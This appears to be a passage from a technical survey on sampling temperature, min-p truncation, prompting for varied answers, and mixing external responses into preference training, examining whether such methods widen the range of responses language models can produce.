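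The budget also affects which questions matter most when choosing a temperature. These are the questions that take about as many samples to solve as the budget allows. With 100 samples, halving a success rate of 1 percent per sample lowers the chance of solving the question from 63 to 39 percent. Halving a rate of 10 percent lowers it by less than one percentage point, and halving a rate of 0.001 percent lowers it by even less.

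A fair test of whether training widens a model's range has to tune the base model's temperature too. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe found that Qwen3-4B, sampled across temperatures up to 1.4, solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the same number as a version trained with reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, the base model had solved fewer problems than the trained version. A higher temperature can still help training widen a policy's range. In the ten-token example, it raises the share of sixteen-response pools that contain the wanted response from 14 to 43 percent, and an update can then make that response common at τ = 1.

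### Cutting off the tail with min-p

Developers often combine a high temperature with a probability cutoff. Min-p truncation, studied in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps a token only if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 9 percent when the most probable token has 90 percent, and 2 percent when it has 20 percent. The sampler therefore keeps few tokens when one has most of the probability, and more when the probability is spread out.

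In the example with 100,000 unsuitable tokens, applying a fraction of 0.05 after raising τ to 2 removes all of them. The ten alternatives then have half the total probability, up from 9 percent at τ = 1. This works because every suitable token in the example ranks above every unsuitable one, and the fraction puts the cutoff between the two groups.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that real rankings are less orderly, with good and bad tokens mixed throughout. They took a partly written response, tried different next tokens, let the model finish each version, and used a judge model to check whether each result was acceptable. They then proved that any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens, even one that picks a new cutoff at every step, must exclude valid responses to keep its output mostly valid. The share of valid responses it excludes approaches 100 percent as the number of positions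 with mixed rankings grows.

They estimated the loss with a filter that, for the first two tokens of a response, kept only tokens the judge had approved. Average semantic diversity was 0.40 with this filter, 0.33 with top-K truncation and 0.29 with min-p, each at its best setting with at least 80 percent valid output. The standard deviations were large, at 0.13 to 0.15, if that is what the reported ranges represent. On a simpler task, naming a US state, the model ranked valid tokens above invalid ones. A rule given only the number of valid next tokens, not which ones they were, achieved perfect validity and diversity, so min-p fell short there because it put the cutoff in the wrong place.

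Min-p can make a high temperature usable, which may help find good responses that plain sampling would miss with the same sampling budget. But like top-K truncation, it narrows the full distribution while making part of it easier to sample.

### Temperature for whole responses

Ordinary temperature adjusts the probabilities for each next token separately. A sequence-level temperature would raise the probability of each whole response to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to one. This would preserve the ranking of responses by probability, which token-level temperature can change.

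Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often. After A, it writes one of two good endings, each half the time. After B, it writes the same good ending 60 percent of the time, and otherwise one of 1,000 equally likely nonsense endings.

| Response | τ = 1 | Token-level τ = 2 | Sequence-level τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with its good ending | 30% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| A with either good ending (each) | 25% | 25% | 3.2% |
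| All nonsense combined | 20% | 48% | 90% |

The sequence-level form keeps the 30 percent response the most likely one, but it makes nonsense more common overall, because the combined probability of thousands of bad responses can grow even when the order of individual responses stays the same.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, built a sequence-level temperature into preference training. The usual objective can remove a great deal of variety. If 80 percent of people prefer one of two answers that the base model writes equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the preferred answer 99.9999 percent of the time. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights:

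expected reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy generates responses that are improbable under the base model. When α = β, the objective is the ordinary KL-regularised one. When α is larger than β, the best policy is the ordinary objective's best policy at a sequence-level temperature of α/β.

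Raising α doesn't always make a rare good response more likely. Take the earlier response with base probability 0.00001 and reward 1, which the ordinary best policy at β = 0.1 produces 18 percent of the time. Doubling α raises this to 32 percent if the base model has only one other response. If it has a million others, all equally likely and with reward 0, the figure falls to 0.05 percent, because the entropy term spreads probability over all of them.

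Trained models did better than one might expect from these exact formulas, perhaps because training on preference pairs never reaches the exact optimum. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained Mistral model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and it often named the doctor Amelia. Raising the token-level temperature to 1.4 gave more varied names but also many strings that weren't words. SPL varied the stories with much less damage to the text. In nine chat comparisons of diversity and quality, SPL beat DPO with ordinary temperature every time and beat every sampling method, including min-p, in six.

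They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 grade-school maths problems and 200 harder ones. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but on hard ones both SPL and DPO with a raised temperature did better when the number of samples was large. For the hardest grade-school problems, SPL's best-of-128 accuracy was 10 percent above standard DPO's and 4 percent above that of higher-temperature DPO. SPL needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128.

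This variety is useful because it includes correct answers, not just rewordings of wrong ones. But the hard problems were only some of the 200 tested, and needing a third fewer samples doesn't take a model far beyond its previous range. As in the GEB experiments, the baseline was DPO, so SPL may only have preserved solutions that DPO would have lost. Other training methods are designed to increase variety through the data or the reward. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), DivPO selects good but rare responses, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

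### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt can alter the candidates more than changing the temperature. If x is the original prompt and x′ asks for five different answers, the samples come from π(·|x′) instead of π(·|x). The parameters are the same, but a response that is very rare after x may be common after x′.

Part of the benefit comes from the model seeing its earlier answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso when asked for a random city. If a model did so 90 percent of the time, there would be a 35 percent chance that ten independent samples all named Valparaíso. If asked for a list of ten different cities, the same model would name at least nine others, provided it followed the instruction. Telling a model to be original does much less; *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that this and rewording the question each helped only marginally.

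In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for several responses and a probability for each. The model writes these probabilities as text; they are not the ones its softmax computes. The prompt can also set an upper limit on the stated probabilities, and lower limits gave more varied responses.

One study traces much of the lost variety to human raters, who tend to prefer typical text. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters gave higher helpfulness scores, on average, to the response that was more probable under a base model. If the reward includes a bonus proportional to log π_ref(y), the best policy raises the base model's probabilities to a power γ greater than 1. With γ = 2, a joke that was ten times as probable as an equally good one becomes 100 times as probable, as it would at a sequence-level temperature of 0.5. Training doesn't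 always cause this narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response at a time. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

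| Task | One response per request | A list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The raters judged stories by their plots and jokes by their set-up and punchline, so the gains there went beyond wording. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. Later tests suggest that the stated probabilities may add little in general. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the valid answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 answers, and 87 percent when the same prompt also used Verbalized Sampling. Geng and colleagues likewise found that plain lists often did better once they had tuned the list length.

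Gacha Decoding uses the model to propose ideas and a random-number generator to choose among them. For a story, the model first names the decisions, such as the setting and the narrator. It then lists options for the first decision, the generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision based on that choice. Five decisions with ten options each allow 100,000 plans. When the model chose from its own lists instead, diversity on chat prompts fell by half because the model favoured options near the middle.

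With Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 Gacha responses to each chat prompt were as varied as 256 from lists. Story diversity also rose on a measure that is less sensitive to wording, based on premise, setting, narrator and five other attributes. Asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, the model wrote several in the second person, which it never did with the other methods. But each Gacha response takes several calls to the model, so equal numbers of finished responses don't take equal computation.

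The results show that models can write many good responses that repeated sampling from one prompt rarely finds, but not that training has given the models anything new. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from one 70-billion-parameter model at different stages of its training. The model scored 45 percent before any fine-tuning. With direct prompts, its score fell to 21 percent after training on example answers and 11 percent after preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30 percent at both later stages, so the prompt recovered part of the original model's variety.

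Preference training could make such responses available without the special prompt. Suppose a good answer has probability 0.0001 after the original prompt and 0.02 after a prompt that asks for alternatives. A pool of sixteen responses would contain it 28 percent of the time with the second prompt, compared with 0.16 percent with the first. If the judge prefers that answer, an update can raise its probability after the original prompt. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* lists Verbalized Sampling among the ways to build candidates for preference data. To fully test whether this widens the space, researchers would have to check whether the trained model writes the new answers when given the original prompt once. Geng and colleagues leave that kind of training to future work.

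## Do responses from outside the model widen the space?

Responses from outside the model don't have to be sampled from it, so a judge can compare them however unlikely the model is to generate them. Getting the model to write such responses itself is harder. The best evidence that training can do this comes from methods that show the model worked examples or partial solutions and later remove them. Mixing other models' responses into preference data also raises benchmark scores, but those scores don't show whether the model has learned to write anything new.

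### People, other models and search programs

People can draw on knowledge and experience that the model lacks, but their time is expensive. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) say that it would be prohibitively expensive to collect from people the kind of long reasoning that current models learn to write before an answer. Many human solutions to maths problems already exist, but they are usually much shorter than this reasoning and work poorly as texts to imitate.

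Editing a model's response takes less work than writing a new one, and it can produce text that the model would almost never sample. Suppose an editor replaces three tokens that each had probability 0.9 with tokens that each had probability 0.001. If the remaining tokens stay as probable as before, the edited text is about 730 million times less probable than the original. But an edit usually keeps the original plan, so editing works better for correcting a response than for finding a different approach.

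Other language models can supply responses cheaply and in any quantity, but they may resemble the model being trained. A search program doesn't depend on what any model tends to write. In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. There are at most 7,680 ways to do this (24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operations and 5 placements of brackets), so a program can try them all. But a search program needs a way to recognise success, so it can't be used for most writing, and it finds an answer without explaining how to reach it.

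### What happens after the judge sees the response

Adding a response to the pool guarantees only that it is available to the judge. The reward model still has to learn what makes the response good, and the policy has to learn to write responses like it.

Suppose a person writes a kind of answer that the base model produces once in a trillion samples. Such answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and the reward model learns this perfectly. Under the usual KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy would write such an answer only once in about 45 million samples. With β = 0.03, it would do so 99.7 percent of the time. But an algorithm that trains only on the policy's own samples would need about 3 trillion draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The reward model can shorten this search if it also scores responses higher when they partly resemble the person's answer, because the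 policy can then approach that answer in steps.

DPO trains on the text of the external response, so the policy doesn't have to sample it first. But the loss depends only on how much the winning response's probability rises relative to the losing response's. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires the ratio of the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. If the losing response starts with a probability of 0.1 percent, training can achieve this by lowering it to about one in 22 million while the winning response stays at one in a trillion. The implied rewards are then correct, but the policy is no more likely to write the winning response than before.

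Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, directly raises the probability of the external text. Preference training can then start from a model that is more likely to produce such answers. But fine-tuning also teaches the model to copy the text's faults.

### Why DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compared DPO trained on a fixed set of preference comparisons with RLHF that fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then optimises the policy on its own samples. They call this RLHF online, although it collects no new judgments after fitting the reward model. Their theorems concern how well the dataset covers the policies that training might produce.

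Global coverage requires a single bound, C_glo, on the coverage coefficient of every policy that training could choose, not just the best one. The coefficient compares each policy with the base model because the theorems assume that the base model wrote the responses in the dataset. If training could choose a policy that always gives the person's answer, C_glo has to be at least a trillion. Partial coverage requires a similar bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the base model is below some threshold, so its constant, C_KL, is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller.

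Song and colleagues proved that DPO falls short of the best value of the regularised objective by at most a constant times C_glo · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implied rewards on the base model's responses. For RLHF, C_KL replaces C_glo and ε is the reward model's error. They also showed that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

Their counterexample has three responses, but the base model writes only two of them. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of those two by 0.01, a mean squared error of just 0.0001. At β = 0.1, each then gets about 90.5 percent of its correct probability, and the remaining 9.5 percent goes to the response that the base model never writes. The loss has no term for that response, so training does not penalise this. The KL divergence from the base model is then infinite, so the regularised score is minus infinity.

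A softmax gives every response some probability, so the loss would be finite in practice. If the base probability of that response were 10⁻⁴⁰, the penalty for writing it 9.5 percent of the time would be about 0.85 points, which is still large when rewards run from 0 to 1.

RLHF avoids this failure because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy starts to write something that the base model almost never writes, it immediately pays a large penalty. The policy that maximises the estimated objective must also score at least as well as the base model, which pays no penalty. If the estimated rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the policy can gain at most 2R′ over the base model, so

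KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

With R′ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the divergence limit is 10. A policy that always gave the one-in-a-trillion answer would have a divergence of 27.6, so RLHF can't produce that policy, even if the reward model correctly scores that answer highest. RLHF needs less coverage because it stays close to responses the base model already writes. The theorem doesn't imply that RLHF explores further than DPO.

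Putting external responses in the dataset improves coverage of those responses. If the kind of answer a person would write makes up a tenth of the data, the ratio that matters for learning its reward is at most 10 instead of a trillion. But global coverage requires covering every response a policy might write, and a few good external answers don't improve coverage of the others. They also don't change the KL penalty, which still compares the policy with the base model.

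Song and colleagues proposed a compromise called HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the fixed comparisons and a KL penalty to fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 69 with DPO to 49 with HyPO, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. The experiment supports their explanation of DPO's weakness. It also shows that staying closer to the base model can improve a policy, so moving further away doesn't necessarily mean the policy has found better responses.

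### Experiments that mix own and external responses

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference data should come from the model in training or from others. The researchers started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tulu 3 project, trained on example answers but not on preferences. For each prompt, they collected four of its responses and four from a pool of other open models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored every response from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to choose the winner of each pair.

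One study used DPO to train on three main kinds of pairs: two of the model's own responses, two external responses, or one of each. Each prompt supplied four pairs, and the gaps between winning and losing scores had the same distribution in every condition. The mixed pairs gave the best average over six benchmarks, 2.56 points above own-only pairs and 1.38 above external-only pairs. External-only pairs therefore did better than own-only pairs by about 1.2 points.

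The gain disappeared when the winner always came from the same source. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| Pairs used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either source can win | 29.39 |
| Own response always wins | 23.37 |
| External response always wins | 15.88 |

The starting model averages 16.87 on the same benchmarks, so training on external winners and its own losers made it slightly worse. This is surprising, because marking an expert's answer as better than the model's own seems an obvious way to use external responses. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial signs of which source wrote a response instead of what made the response good. DPO also kept lowering the probability of the model's own responses without reliably teaching it what to write instead. The researchers paired high-scoring winners with low-scoring losers in both one-sided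 conditions, which may account for part of the drop. In another experiment, they found that training on pairs with large score gaps produced results 5.42 points lower than training on pairs with moderate gaps.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, used the same Tulu model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took external responses from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and had a reward model choose the winners and losers. Their method draws half the training data from each source and keeps the total number of pairs the same. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were:

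| Model and dataset | Before | Own only | External only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 15.2% | 14.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 15.3% | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.3% | 27.9% | 29.4% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 29.1% |

The mixture outperformed single-source training in all four cases. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the Tulu results, and the Llama results average 3.0. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks in every case, usually by about a point. Equal shares did best for both models among the mixing ratios they tried on UltraFeedback.

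The two sources helped with different tasks. Llama's own responses gave better results than external ones in maths (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points). External responses gave better results in creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). An even mixture may therefore do well on a general benchmark partly because the benchmark contains both kinds of task.

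### New content, better quality or stronger contrast

External responses can improve training even when the model could have written them itself. They may be better than the model's own responses, or differ from them in ways that make the comparison more informative.

He et al. kept the score gaps the same in each condition, so their results count against one version of the contrast explanation. But pairs with the same gap can differ in quality, such as one scored 9 and 7 and another scored 3 and 1. With the gaps controlled, pairs whose winners scored at least 8 outperformed pairs whose winners scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, several times the gain from mixing sources.

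Quality probably matters in Li and Khashabi's experiment too. The responses in their mixture had an average reward of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for the Llama model's own responses at temperature 1. When they sought more varied responses from the model by raising the temperature or prompting for variety, both the average reward and the trained model's scores fell. Keeping only the best 40 percent of the external pairs improved the mixture further.

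Average quality can't be the whole explanation, however. If the mixture's reward lies between those of its two sources, the external responses must have scored even higher than the mixture, so training on them alone should have worked best. Instead, it gave a win rate of 27.9 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for the mixture. The model's own responses may still be useful because they show the judge the mistakes it actually makes.

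A better control would replace each external response with one of the model's own that has the same score and a similar length, selected from a much larger pool. If these replacements produced the same gain, the external responses would have helped because of their quality. If the external responses still did better, researchers could look for the content that made the difference and count how often the base and trained models produce it in the same number of samples.

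### How different are other models' answers?

Another model helps with discovery if it often writes good responses that the model in training rarely writes. Suppose a kind of response has probability p under the model in training and q under the other model. A pool with N samples from one and M from the other contains at least one such response with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N · (1 − q)^M

With p = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and eight samples from each model, the chance is 7.8 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for sixteen samples from the model in training. If q is also 0.0001, the second model doesn't help.

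Different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 responses per question from each. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then computed the cosine similarity between the lists. Texts with closely related meanings usually score near 1. Among the 25 models they describe in most detail, average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

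These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same question usually are. Responses to unrelated questions score about 0.11, but they also differ in topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the models and found that pairs answering the same question with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to identify the ideas. Two models can therefore have an average similarity of 0.71 even if many of their answers contain different ideas.

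Some repetition remains after this correction. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent of same-question pairs were above that level, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but smaller than it appeared in the original comparison. They don't know whether people would repeat themselves less, because most of the answers they collected in a small human trial appeared to come from language models.

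Their analysis of metaphors about time is more useful for judging what a mixed pool would contain. A language model labelled what each of 2,150 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of them, and a thief, the next most common choice, in 4.5 percent. The remaining responses contained many rare comparisons. There were 144 different comparisons in total, or 78 without one model that wrote long lists of ideas. If each of eight models chose a river 90.2 percent of the time, a pool with one response from each would contain only rivers 44 percent of the time, the same as for eight samples from a single model. Adding models would help more if each had its own favourite alternatives, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

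Neither study measures q for the good responses that a particular base model almost never writes. Two models can give similar answers on typical problems and still differ greatly on hard ones, where one may be able to use a method that the other can't. High average similarity is a reason to doubt that using many models automatically provides a wide pool of responses, but any one of them may still add useful responses.

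### Demonstrations and partial solutions

External text can also go in the prompt, and the model writes the rest. Like a prompt that asks for variety, this can make rare responses common enough to be rewarded, and training may then make them common even without the external text.

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added worked examples of other problems to some training prompts. At the start of training, half the prompts included two solved examples. That share fell steadily to zero by the last step, so the model increasingly had to solve problems without them. For most tasks, a program solved the 20 example problems and GPT-5.2 wrote out the reasoning. The model in training wrote every response that received a reward, and the researchers tested it without examples.

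They trained two models of three billion parameters on five kinds of puzzle. The method beat ordinary GRPO for both models on all five, although several gains were small. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were:

| Puzzle | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 1.3% | 53.3% | 75.7% |
| The 24 game | 4.3% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| Finding a rule for a row of numbers | 4.7% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
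| Spelling words backwards | 4.3% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Transforming a grid of numbers | 1.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

Examples alone achieved much less. When Agashe and colleagues gave them to the untrained Qwen model, it sorted 8.7 percent of the word lists correctly.

POPE helps the model by giving it part of a solution to the problem itself. Qu and colleagues chose maths problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost never solved, even with up to 128 attempts at each. They gave the model the beginning of a solution from a human or another reliable source, told it to build on this, and rewarded a correct final answer. They never trained the model to reproduce the solution, and the training set also included the same problems without help.

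Training from a partial solution could easily fail to help with the whole problem. Suppose a solution needs an unusual first step that the model takes with probability 0.0001, after which it finishes correctly 20 percent of the time. Without help, it succeeds once in 50,000 attempts. If we provide the first step, a group of eight attempts contains a success 83 percent of the time. If training then raises the chance of finishing to 80 percent but leaves the first step as rare as before, the model still succeeds without help only once in 12,500 attempts.

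Qu and colleagues argue that the model also learns to reach the useful starting point, because it revisits the hint while reasoning. It may restate the idea, question it or try it another way. Its own text then contains parts of the approach, and a reward can reinforce them. They add that this works best when the model is already good at following instructions, since it must use a hint it couldn't have written itself.

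Some other ways of encouraging exploration failed on these problems. Rewarding the model for less predictable tokens made its output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Adding easier problems to the training set didn't help either, because the model mostly improved on the easier ones.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) describes LUFFY, a method that mixes complete external solutions with the model's own responses during training. Even if all seven of the model's own responses are wrong, one correct external solution gives the group a nonzero average reward and a response to reinforce. The model at first imitated the external solutions, and its responses approached them in length. Its own samples mattered more later. Throughout training, its choice of tokens remained more varied than under reinforcement learning on its own samples alone, but this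 variety isn't itself evidence of new correct solutions. Qu and colleagues had less success training directly on external solutions. In their experiments, imitating the solutions first often limited later gains, and including them in reinforcement learning made training unstable.

### Does the ability remain when the help is gone?

In both sets of experiments, much of the improvement remained without the outside help. Agashe and colleagues' models kept their advantage as the examples disappeared from the prompts, and all the scores in the table come from prompts without examples. POPE also improved results on unaided competition problems. On tests including AIME 2025, its best scores were 58 percent with one sample per problem and 83 percent with sixteen, compared with 48 and 77 percent for the base model. On the hard training problems, it solved 10 percent more than the alternatives when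 sampled without hints. Some of this gain could come from remembering answers, because training used the same problems, but remembering answers can't explain the gain on new competition problems.

Including examples in too many prompts can prevent the model from retaining the ability. On the row-of-numbers puzzle, Agashe and colleagues' method reached 31 percent when half the prompts initially included examples, 26 percent when none did, and 23 percent when all did. With another training algorithm, RLOO, examples raised the score on word sorting from 20 to 67 percent but lowered it on the grid puzzle from 8.7 to 1.7 percent. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the examples have to suit the task.

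A lasting gain in success rate doesn't by itself mean that the model can solve problems its base model never could. Before training, the Qwen model sorted words correctly 1.3 percent of the time. If every list had that chance of being sorted correctly, 256 attempts at each list would solve 97 percent of the lists, more than the trained model solved with one attempt at each.

The strongest evidence of widening comes from Q, an unusual programming language for financial data. Agashe and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of Q code. It solved none of the 136 test problems in five attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO raised its success rate to 5.0 percent, and GRPO with examples raised it to 26.3 percent.

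If 680 attempts produce no success, the average success rate is below 0.44 percent with 95 percent confidence, so sixteen attempts per problem would solve at most about 7 percent of the problems. The trained model solved far more than that with a single attempt. Ordinary GRPO produced valid code more often (89 percent of the time, compared with 81), so learning to write valid code doesn't explain most of the gain over it. This training therefore extended what the model could do with sixteen samples per problem. Agashe and colleagues don't compare the trained model with thousands of samples from the base model, which might solve some of the same problems.

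### What outside responses cost

External responses don't reduce the need for judgments. He and colleagues scored eight responses per prompt and also had to run the other models. Assuming that the external response is always better would take less work, but their experiment with external winners shows that this can give very poor results. A judge may also favour one source for reasons unrelated to quality. Their main judge was a Llama model, and the external pool included other Llama models, so some of the preferences could reflect a shared style.

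The model can also learn the source's mistakes. A program can guarantee that the answer to an example problem is correct, but it doesn't check the reasoning that GPT-5.2 adds. In one word-sorting response that Agashe and colleagues reproduce, the trained model closely follows the examples' method and looks up the numerical code of each word's first letter. That method works here, but a faulty method that usually gives the right answer would also earn rewards, because training checks only the answer.

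When the external responses come from another language model, that model's coverage limits exploration. People and search programs can supply responses that both models miss, but people can write only a limited number, and search programs need tasks whose answers they can check.
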